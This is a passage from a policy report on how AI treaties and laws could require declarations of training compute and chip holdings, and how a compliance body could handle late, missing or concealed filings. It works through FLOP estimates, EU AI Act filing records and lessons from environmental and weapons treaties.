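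A government could report the same overrun every year, apologise and change nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this wherever a limit is expensive to meet. Leniency towards honest parties should therefore shrink with each repeated overrun, unless the party has kept to its plan or has shown that the help it needed never came. North Korea could make a fair case that it never received the help it needed, so the committee should have found out what the UN sanctions allowed before the parties imposed the trade ban.

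## Deciding what an AI declaration must contain

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could act on North Korea's reports because everyone knew the figures meant tonnes of a listed chemical made or consumed in a calendar year. Governments have no equivalent reporting form for AI. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, places international proposals to control computing power at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Anyone drafting a declaration has to work from those proposals and a few domestic laws, which differ on what to count, who files and when.

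### What the proposals would have parties declare

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set three thresholds for training compute:

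- They would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).
- They would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.
- A government would have to report any other run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, whether its own or a company's.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered it.

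The report goes to a new Coalition Technical Body and must include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, so the filing is both a declaration and a permit application. Developers can carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone.

Each government must also register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It is due 120 days after the agreement takes effect, with updates at least every 90 days. Governments must give 14 days' notice before chips move, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction.

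The 120 days look optimistic even by MIRI's own estimates. In an appendix to the draft, MIRI expects governments to register clusters of 100 H100s by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. It also estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a government may honestly not know how many chips its country holds. Six countries missed the six-month deadline for their first HFC baselines, despite years of reporting other chemicals.

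The MIRI draft also describes a less demanding start, in which the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs. Once a year they would confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems, including each system's purpose and hardware, and the locations and capacities of their data centres. They would not share the models or algorithms. Governments could probably agree on a form like this much sooner than on one that required them to hand over training data.

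In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose requiring organisations that own or use large amounts of computing power to file two declarations with a government body or a third party, one about the chips they own and one about what they do with them. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, or the work thousands of chips can do over several months, and policymakers would set the exact number. The declaration of use would include the finished models, the data and the code. Because these are a company's most valuable secrets, inspectors would test them inside secure hardware that releases little more than the result.

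Other proposals require less. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers an agreement under which states tell an international organisation about their most advanced AI chips and the machines that make such chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), chip makers report their production and sales to an international registry, and inspectors compare the entries with customs papers and buyers' records. The simplest register of chip use in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is a data centre's log of its jobs, in which the operator records each job's size, the model and project it was for, and whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one.

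If the agreement restricts training methods as well as compute, the form must describe how the developer trains the model in addition to giving the size of the run. The MIRI draft allows only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review training on monitored clusters for signs of banned research. Describing the training method makes the form much harder to fill in and check, so an agreement that limits only compute should leave that description out.

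### What the law already requires

Thresholds in treaty proposals are generally lower than those in legislation, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals. Existing laws also require far less information than the proposals would.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a declaration of a training run. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as one test of whether a model is "general-purpose". Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The notice must give the estimated compute and how it was estimated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't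 sign code of practice*. The two weeks can begin before the model reaches the threshold, once the developer can expect to reach it. The Act does not require anyone to declare a stock of chips.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* describes how the law applies to large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million including affiliates. They must publish safety information and report critical incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). A developer must calculate its training compute to know whether the law applies, but it does not have to send the state the figure, so the state receives no calculation to check if the developer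 decides it is just below 10^26.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenues above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty requires them to declare their training compute or chips.

| | Threshold | Training compute declared? | Chips declared? | Deadline for the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
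| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP to report, 10^24 banned | Yes, with code and data | Yes, clusters above 16 H100s | Training: before the run. Chips: 120 days, then every 90 |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips, for months | Yes, with models, data and code | Yes, large clusters | At regular intervals |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, with the method | No | Two weeks |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | No | No | None |
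| New York, RAISE Act | Main duties above $500 million revenue | No | No | None |

An international body could borrow an EU form for training runs, but it would have to design a chip register from scratch.

### One training run, several honest totals

Suppose a developer in Verania, the invented country from earlier sections, trains a language model with 400 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The training text has 40 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. This gives the usual estimate:

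training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is 4 per cent below a threshold of 10^26. The developer then spends a further 10 per cent on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked:

9.6 × 10^25 × 1.1 = 1.056 × 10^26 FLOP

The model is now above the threshold if reinforcement learning counts. It does under SB 53, which adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives two reasons for counting only "pre-training", the first and usually longest stage. Later stages were small at the time, and other companies often fine-tune the same model repeatedly,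 which makes a running total impractical. The first reason has weakened because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, but the second still holds, particularly for models that anyone can download.

Another question is whether to count the compute used to generate training text. Suppose a larger model, with 2 trillion parameters and trained using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, generated 2 trillion of the 40 trillion training tokens. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP in all. Heim and Koessler quote a passage of the EU Act that counts the generation of such "synthetic data". Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, would also count the compute used to train the larger model.

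| What the rule counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.96 × 10^26 |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10^26 |
| Both, plus writing the synthetic data | 1.14 × 10^26 |
| Both, plus training the larger model | 3.06 × 10^26 |

Aguirre's rule is reasonable because a small model trained on a large one's output can pick up abilities that its own compute would not explain. But a developer that buys its training text may not know how much compute went into the model that wrote it.

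Even if everyone agrees on which stages count, the method of estimation matters. EU guidelines allow developers to estimate operations from the model's design, as above, or to track the use of their chips, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Suppose the pre-training took 25,000 H100s 112 days. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40 per cent of full speed, the total is:

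25,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 9,676,800 seconds = 9.57 × 10^25 FLOP

The two methods agree well. But if the engineers had put the average at 42 per cent, the total would have been 1.005 × 10^26, which is over the threshold before any reinforcement learning. Developers sometimes save memory by doing part of the calculation twice. If they repeat the whole prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, or 1.28 × 10^26 in total. The formula does not count this extra work.

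The word "parameters" can cause a much larger error. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion, its pre-training took 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a clerk who entered all 400 billion would overstate the compute tenfold.

Honest developers may also train a model in stages, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a cheat could split one job to make it look like several. The MIRI draft sets its limits for each run, and its articles on definitions and training do not specify whether successive runs on one model count toward a single total. Ten rounds of further training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be below the limit for existing models, but together they would use nine times that limit.

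A second company may do the later training. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the original training used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 3.2 × 10^25. A second company could add 3 × 10^25 without reaching it, bringing the model's total to 1.26 × 10^26. A treaty with a 10^26 threshold would have to settle which company reports this. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A fixed threshold like this is easier to apply, because the second company doesn't need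 to know how much compute the first one used.

### Counting each chip once

A chip is an object with a serial number, so a register of chips ought to be simpler:

closing stock = opening stock + purchases − sales − chips scrapped

A cloud company in Verania starts the year with 50,000 H100s, buys 20,000, sells 5,000 and scraps 3,000, which leaves 62,000. An AI developer in the same country owns 8,000. It also rents 12,000 of the cloud company's chips and another 10,000 in a data centre abroad. Verania therefore has 70,000 working chips on its territory, but its government could honestly declare several other totals.

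| Who declares what | Verania's total |
|---|---|
| Owners declare the chips they own | 70,000 |
| Owners and users both declare, and the government adds everything up | 92,000 |
| Companies declare only chips that they both own and use | 58,000 |
| Owners declare, and scrapped chips count until someone certifies their destruction | 73,000 |

The total of 92,000 counts the 12,000 chips that the developer rents at home twice, much as Zambia counted refrigerants once as a mixture and again as ingredients. The 10,000 foreign chips should appear in the other country's register, but if that country is outside the agreement and only owners file, no register will include them. The total of 58,000 also leaves out rented chips, because it includes only chips that their owners use themselves.

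It is still useful to have both owners and users file, as Baker and colleagues propose, because an inspector can compare the two declarations. The national total should then come from the owners' figures alone, with the users' figures as a check.

Declarations can also omit chips that are in transit on the reporting date. If the cloud company ships its 5,000 chips on 28 December and the buyer receives them on 4 January, neither has them on the last day of the year. Bosnia and Herzegovina's baseline was wrong partly because customs had recorded an import in the year after it took place. The MIRI draft's notice of transfers would reveal these omissions if the sender and the recipient both confirmed the date.

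*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on ways to track AI hardware, points out that the agreement also has to specify which chips count. The paper covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary graphics cards, while the MIRI draft may include any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Two countries with identical equipment could declare very different amounts under these two definitions. The minimum cluster size also affects how much is declared. A university with 15 H100s in each of four unconnected buildings would declare nothing under the MIRI draft, although it owns 60.

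To add up different chips, the draft converts them into H100-equivalents, and here a unit error is easy to make. An H100 is about twice as fast when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If an owner of 10,000 chips of similar power divides their 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed, it will declare 20,000 equivalents. One way round this is to multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, which gives its "total processing performance". The H100 then gets nearly the same score in either format:

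989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 15,824 (in trillions)

Sixteen H100s together perform 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion operations a second. The draft's definitions therefore use the figure 15,824 twice, as the score of one chip and as the speed of sixteen. An official who confused the two could declare a sixteenth of the country's chips or sixteen times the actual number, even if every serial number were correct.

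### Drafting rules

Many of these errors arise because filers convert or add up figures before they report them. Belize's unit error came to light only when officials went back to the invoices. A form should fix the unit and the formula, and ask for the numbers that go into it. For a training run, these are the parameters used for each token, the number of tokens, the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, their average speed as a share of the maximum, and the number format. The compliance body can then calculate the total computation once from the parameters and tokens and once from the chip data, and ask about any large gap.

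The form should also state whether each figure is a total or a rate. WilmerHale's summary describes the EU's measure of training compute as a number of operations "per second", though the law counts total operations. A rate of 10^25 operations per second would require about ten billion H100s. That would be clearly implausible in a declaration, but the same mistake with a smaller figure could look plausible.

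Filers should give a figure, not just tick a box, even when the figure is below the limit. Limits may change, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to raise a cap on training compute in stages. A figure from 2027 would still be meaningful in 2030, when a record that the run was "below the limit" would be of little use.

The reporting threshold should be well below the limit. If both are 10^26, a developer can avoid filing by choosing the narrowest way of counting, which gives 9.6 × 10^25, and nobody else will see the calculation. If reporting starts at 5 × 10^25, the developer has to file whichever method in the example it uses, and the compliance body can decide what counts. The MIRI draft sets its reporting threshold much lower, at a hundredth of its limit for new models, which catches more mistakes but produces many more forms. A factor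 of two is enough to cover the differences in this example, unless the training of other models also counts.

Declarations should include explicit zeros because both AI proposals and existing laws mostly require a report only when something happens, so a missing report could mean either that nothing happened or that someone failed to report. A quarterly form could require each government to state when no run above the threshold began that quarter, and to enter a zero for every type of chip it does not have. An official can still sign a false zero, as the CFC-11 case showed, but a blank entry would no longer be treated as a zero.

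The form for each declaration should name one organisation that must file it. The legal owner could declare a chip and name the company that uses it, and the developer could declare a training run and name the data centre. A company that trains somebody else's model further should identify the original model and include the compute used to train it in the total. If the company doesn't know that figure, the compliance body should supply one from its own records or set a standard estimate. The government would then combine these declarations and be responsible for the national total, because the treaty binds the government.

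Annual deadlines are too slow for training runs. If the Veranian run began on 1 January 2027, it would end in late April, but under the Montreal timetable the report would not be due until 30 September 2028, 17 months later. A deadline counted from when a run crosses a threshold can also come too late, because this run would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes and 10^25 in 12 days. The deadline should therefore be counted from an earlier event, such as the decision to reserve the chips. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that large runs take "considerable planning", including allocating computing power in advance, so developers can predict when they will cross the threshold. A chip register changes more slowly, so it can have regular reporting dates, with separate notices when chips are sold, moved or destroyed.

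A declaration filed before a run is a forecast, so even a careful developer will have to revise it. The developer may stop the run early or add reinforcement learning it had not planned. The form therefore needs a second entry for the final total, due a fixed number of days after training ends. The developer should also file again as soon as a change of plan would take the run over a threshold. Each correction should state the old figure, the new one, the reason and the evidence, and the compliance body should keep both versions. If the error lies in the method, as Zambia's did, the developer should recalculate the total for every run it has declared using that method.

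## Handling missing, late and wrong AI declarations

No international body collects declarations about AI yet, so there are no reporting failures to study at that level. The nearest evidence comes from the European Union, whose AI Act has required developers since August 2025 to notify the European Commission of their largest models and to publish a summary of the data used to train each new general-purpose model. For the first year, the Commission could not penalize developers who failed to do so, which allows a rough comparison of filing with and without penalties.

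### What developers have filed so far

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, if the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that its developer did not notify, it may classify the model itself. It must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026 there was no sign of that list or of any count of notifications, so outsiders could not work out what share of models above the threshold had been declared. The Commission has said only that its AI Office, which supervises these developers, received information from them during the first year.

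The training-data summaries are public, so outsiders can count them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to publish them applies at once to models released since 2 August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries to assess in March 2026, seven months after the duty began. None came from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Two of the three researchers work with the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which has continued to count the summaries.

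| Date | Summaries found | Models thought to lack one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The August figures come from AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the later ones come from its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The number of summaries doubled, but the share barely changed because AIAL also found more models without one. Neither percentage is a true filing rate. The 80 include early Microsoft models such as Phi-1, whose summaries were not due until 2027, and some of the 46 may be variants that another model's summary already covers.

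The leading developers started to publish between March and August 2026, as the date approached when the Commission could start fining them. Lack of staff or money can't explain the delay, since small teams of researchers had already managed to publish. Blankvoort and colleagues think the large companies were exploiting the gap between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March an official at the AI Office also described the larger developers as hesitant to share information and some smaller ones as forthcoming. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the parties that reported late were mostly the poorer ones.

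Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice made less difference than one might hope. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories for releasing new models without a summary that met the official template. More than half of the 46 models on the tracker's missing list belong to Google, Anthropic or OpenAI.

Many of the summaries that did appear were incomplete. In August, AIAL gave most of them a C for transparency and a C- or D for usefulness. The template includes a question about which websites a developer collected text from, but no developer listed them. Some summaries used wording such as "may use", so the reader can't tell whether the company actually did what was described. On the later tracker, no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google scores above C+, while both from Pleias, a small French developer, score A or A+.

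These summaries describe data, and rivals can read them. Developers might be more willing to give a figure for training compute to an authority that kept it confidential. They have become less willing to publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. Part of the fall may have occurred because the questions and the companies scored changed. But AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and did not do so in 2025.

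A company can be open in general and still fail to send a particular form. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the best result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Yet the AIAL tracker has no summary from IBM and lists four of its models as missing one.

### Declarations where secrecy matters more

Two weapons treaties help test whether the environmental pattern holds when governments have military secrets to protect. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports since 1987 on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are politically but not legally binding, and the convention has no inspectors. For most of that time fewer than half of the parties filed, though in recent years the share has been a little over half, not far from the Basel Convention's 60 per cent. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes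 declarations a legal duty and does have inspectors, and nearly all of its 193 parties have filed their initial declarations, some of them very late. The United States declared its chemical industry about three years late because it first needed a law and regulations requiring companies to supply the figures.

Missing and late declarations are therefore common in security treaties too, often for the same mundane reasons. But the worst breaches came from governments that had filed. The Soviet Union submitted its biological reports while running a huge secret weapons programme. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, amended the declaration many times as inspectors found gaps, and used sarin again in 2017. A government with something to hide may file because a missing form would attract attention.

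### An order of work

The environmental committees' experience suggests that a body for AI should list who must file, flag every gap automatically, allow a short time for corrections, compare the figures with independent records, and then escalate whatever remains unexplained. Some of these steps would work better for AI than for chemicals or waste, and others would work much worse.

Listing who must file a declaration would be harder under an AI treaty than under the Montreal Protocol. The Montreal secretariat has a complete list of the protocol's 198 parties. An AI treaty would also have a list of states, but each government would have to find out which companies under its authority own enough chips, or train large enough models, to have to file one. The AIAL researchers often couldn't tell which models a summary covered. Google published one document for a whole family of models, and OpenAI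 published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may or may not count as a separate model.

Basing the list on chips would be simpler. A company would join the list when it acquired more than a set number of chips, and would then file every quarter, entering a zero if it had started no large run. The list would be short. Borak (2026) reported that the Commission's first requests for information under the Act, in August, went to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Governments would probably insist on leaving out military data centres. If so, the treaty should state the exclusion, so that nobody mistakes missing military data for a declaration of zero.

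Flagging gaps automatically is the easiest step to copy. The Paris committee opened 208 cases at one meeting, and a body with 40 declarants could spot gaps with a calendar. But this requires everyone to file in one place. The Dublin researchers found some summaries almost by accident, on pages separate from the rest of a model's documentation, and AIAL describes finding the summaries as the largest difficulty of the project.

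The political case for automatic notices may be stronger for AI than for the environment. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. An official choosing which company to pursue first would feel that pressure, but a standard letter that every late declarant receives on the same day is harder to object to.

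Declarants should have much less time to make corrections than parties have under the environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol gives a party three months to explain a figure above its limit. The invented training run in the previous section took 112 days, so a developer could nearly finish it while the body waited for an answer. To plan and pay for a run, a leading developer has to know how many chips it is using and for how long, so two weeks would probably be enough. Weak capacity is a much better excuse for a university that has just crossed the threshold, or for a government compiling its first national total. The body could give these declarants longer for their first filing and send someone to help them, as the Multilateral Fund's consultants helped developing countries.

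Independent records matter more for AI declarations than for any environmental treaty. A compliance body could compare declarations with chip makers' sales, customs records, data centres' logs and electricity bills. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 25,000 of them need up to about 17.5 megawatts before cooling. If the owner declared half of them idle all quarter but the electricity bills suggested that nearly all were in use, the body would have good reason to ask the owner about the discrepancy.

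People are another source of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for employees and others who work with a developer, a complaint form, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. None of these depends on what the developer has filed. Employees may know about a run the developer never declared, although those in a military programme would risk prison by reporting it.

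With few declarants, a body could check them all. Kyoto's reviews took roughly 4,000 working days a year for around 40 countries. The same effort for 40 AI declarants would occupy about 18 people full-time. According to Soares, the AI Office has 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, and the Commission has proposed another 38 posts. These staff have other work, but their number is of the right order of magnitude. Getting access to the relevant records would be harder, because companies treat them as trade secrets and armed forces treat theirs as state secrets. This kind of checking would therefore transfer reasonably well to commercial data centres but badly to military ones.

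Escalation works in the EU because companies want to sell there. The Commission can request information, examine a model, order the developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and have the model taken off the market. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, so it does not have to prove that the refusal hid anything. In July, the Commission adopted detailed procedures for running such cases and gaining access to models, according to the law firm Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

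An international body would have nothing like this. It would deal with governments, and those with the most chips are also the ones other governments least want to confront. It could ask questions, request an inspection and publish the answer or the refusal. Anything stronger would depend on what the other parties were willing to withhold, such as chips, the machines that make them, or access to their data centres.

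### An invented year

Suppose a new compliance body has 40 declarants, each filing once a quarter, and one hides a training run above the limit. The numbers are invented.

| Filings in the year | Number | Cases opened |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 24 | 24 |
| On time but found to be wrong | 8 | 8 |
| On time, with no error found | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 32 |

The body's annual report would record 32 cases, all of them reporting failures, and no overruns. As with CFC-11, the worst breach of the year, here the hidden run, would not be among the cases. The company sent the form that should have declared the run on the right day with every box filled in, so the form is one of the 128 in the third row. A reader of the report might wrongly conclude that the limit is working and that the paperwork needs attention.

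The count of 32 cases also depends on the rules. If the body allowed a two-week grace period and 18 of the 24 late forms arrived within it, there would be 14 cases, most of them about wrong figures rather than lateness. The 24 late filings might come from 24 companies that each slipped once or from six that were late every quarter. The body should publish the number of companies as well as the number of late filings, because the two situations call for different responses.

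The run would also stay hidden if the body persuaded everyone to file on time and corrected all eight errors. The chance of finding it depends on the checks. Suppose a thorough comparison with chip and electricity records would expose such a run six times in ten. If the body checks ten of the 40 declarants at random each year, it has a one in four chance of picking the right company, and so a 15 per cent chance of finding the run. Checking all 40 would raise that to 60 per cent.

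### What lateness is worth as evidence

It is tempting to treat a late form as a warning sign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much of a warning it is. Suppose the body starts by thinking that any given declarant has a 2 per cent chance of concealing a run. Honest declarants file late 15 per cent of the time, about the rate in the invented year, and concealers are late three times as often, or 45 per cent of the time. Once a declarant has filed late, the chance that it is concealing something is:

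(0.02 × 0.45) ÷ (0.02 × 0.45 + 0.98 × 0.15) = 0.009 ÷ 0.156 = 5.8%

That is nearly three times the starting figure, but about 16 out of every 17 late declarants would still be concealing nothing. The result depends entirely on the assumption that concealers are more likely to declare late.

| How often concealers file late | Chance that a late declarant is concealing a run |
|---|---|
| 45%, three times as often as others | 5.8% |
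| 15%, as often as others | 2.0% |
| 5%, a third as often as others | 0.7% |

In the second row, a late form is not evidence either way. In the third, it is mildly reassuring, because companies with something to hide take care to file on time. Nobody knows which row describes AI developers. The Soviet and Syrian filings suggest that the lower rows fit better, at least for governments that plan their concealment. In the small Montreal sample for 2024, late reports were no more likely than punctual ones to show a possible overrun, though governments had declared those overruns themselves.

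One cause, such as an unfilled job in the legal department, can easily make a company late all year. The fourth late form then adds hardly any evidence to the first. A body that applies the first row's assumption to each of four late quarters in a row would raise its suspicion from 2 per cent to 62 per cent, because that calculation treats each late form as separate evidence.

A mismatch with outside records is much better evidence of concealment than a late form. Suppose a comparison finds a mismatch for 60 per cent of concealers but only 5 per cent of honest declarants, who may have made a clerical error. By the same formula, a mismatch raises the probability of concealment from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. A mismatch and a late form together would raise it to about 42 per cent if the two were unrelated, and to rather less if badly run companies tend to produce both. Lateness can therefore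 help decide which mismatches to investigate first, but it would be a poor reason to accuse anyone.

### Help, presumption or inspection

The AI Office prefers to start by helping developers. The European Commission calls the Office's technical talks with them "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the first year of supervision as very cooperative, but his firm represents developers, so he saw it from their side. There is a good case for starting with help, because a developer that expects a fine for every mistake will have its lawyers write the answers. The duties are also new, and some of the questions are hard enough that developers disagree in good faith, for example about what counts towards a training run.

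The first year also shows the limits of this approach, since the leading developers already had everything the AI Office could have supplied and mostly waited anyway. Campaigners wanted the Office to be firmer from the start. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter to the Commission, told Soares that the message was to "use the powers, actively and early", and to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

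According to Mätzler, the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions. It is too early to judge the answers. But "assist first" in the EU now means help backed by the threat of a penalty, unlike the Paris committee's policy, which carries no penalty.

A stricter rule would treat a missing declaration as a breach of the limit until the declarant proved otherwise, so that failing to declare would be no safer than admitting an overrun. Nobody seems to have proposed the full rule for AI, but parts of it exist. The MIRI draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and the Commission can classify a model that nobody has notified to it. The rule would be fairer to rich AI companies than to a ministry with one statistician.

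But the presumption would usually be false. Even on the assumption least favourable to late filers in the table above, about 94 per cent of them are concealing nothing. If the body announced every quarter that several companies had presumably broken a limit on dangerous AI, and nearly all of them turned out only to have filed late, people would soon stop listening. Between military rivals, a false presumption could do more harm, because a government might act on it.

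A chip register would allow a narrower version. The body could assume that a silent declarant had used all its chips for training, and calculate the largest run they could have carried out. For 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at a cautiously high 60 per cent of full speed, that is:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.60 × 7,776,000 seconds = 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This company could not have broken a limit of 10^26 FLOP in one quarter, so a reminder is enough. A company with 50,000 chips could have reached 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the body should send an inspector. It could also refuse to approve any new run by that company until the form arrives. This approach puts pressure on companies to declare without accusing them of anything, and it gives most attention to those that could be concealing the most computation.

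Baker and colleagues propose inspections, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry of chip sales. Both rely less on what developers say. The best argument for them is the hidden run in the invented year, which scrutinising the forms, however closely, would not have revealed. Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so there are fewer places to look than there were for a gas that someone could make in a disused workshop.

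Chip records also have gaps. They are weakest for chips sold before the register began, including any that smugglers have already moved, and they show where a chip is but not what it is doing. An inspector who finds 30,000 chips running in a data centre learns little unless the owner has already declared their use. If the owner has declared that the chips answer customers' questions, and the evidence points to a large training run, the body is dealing with both a probable overrun and a false declaration, and the owner can no longer claim to have forgotten to file.

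A body with 40 declarants should probably spend most of its staff time on that comparison, including for companies that always file on time. It can automate the reminders and offer help only to small or first-time declarants. If a large developer's form has not arrived after two weeks, the hold on new runs and the inspection should follow automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to confront that particular company.
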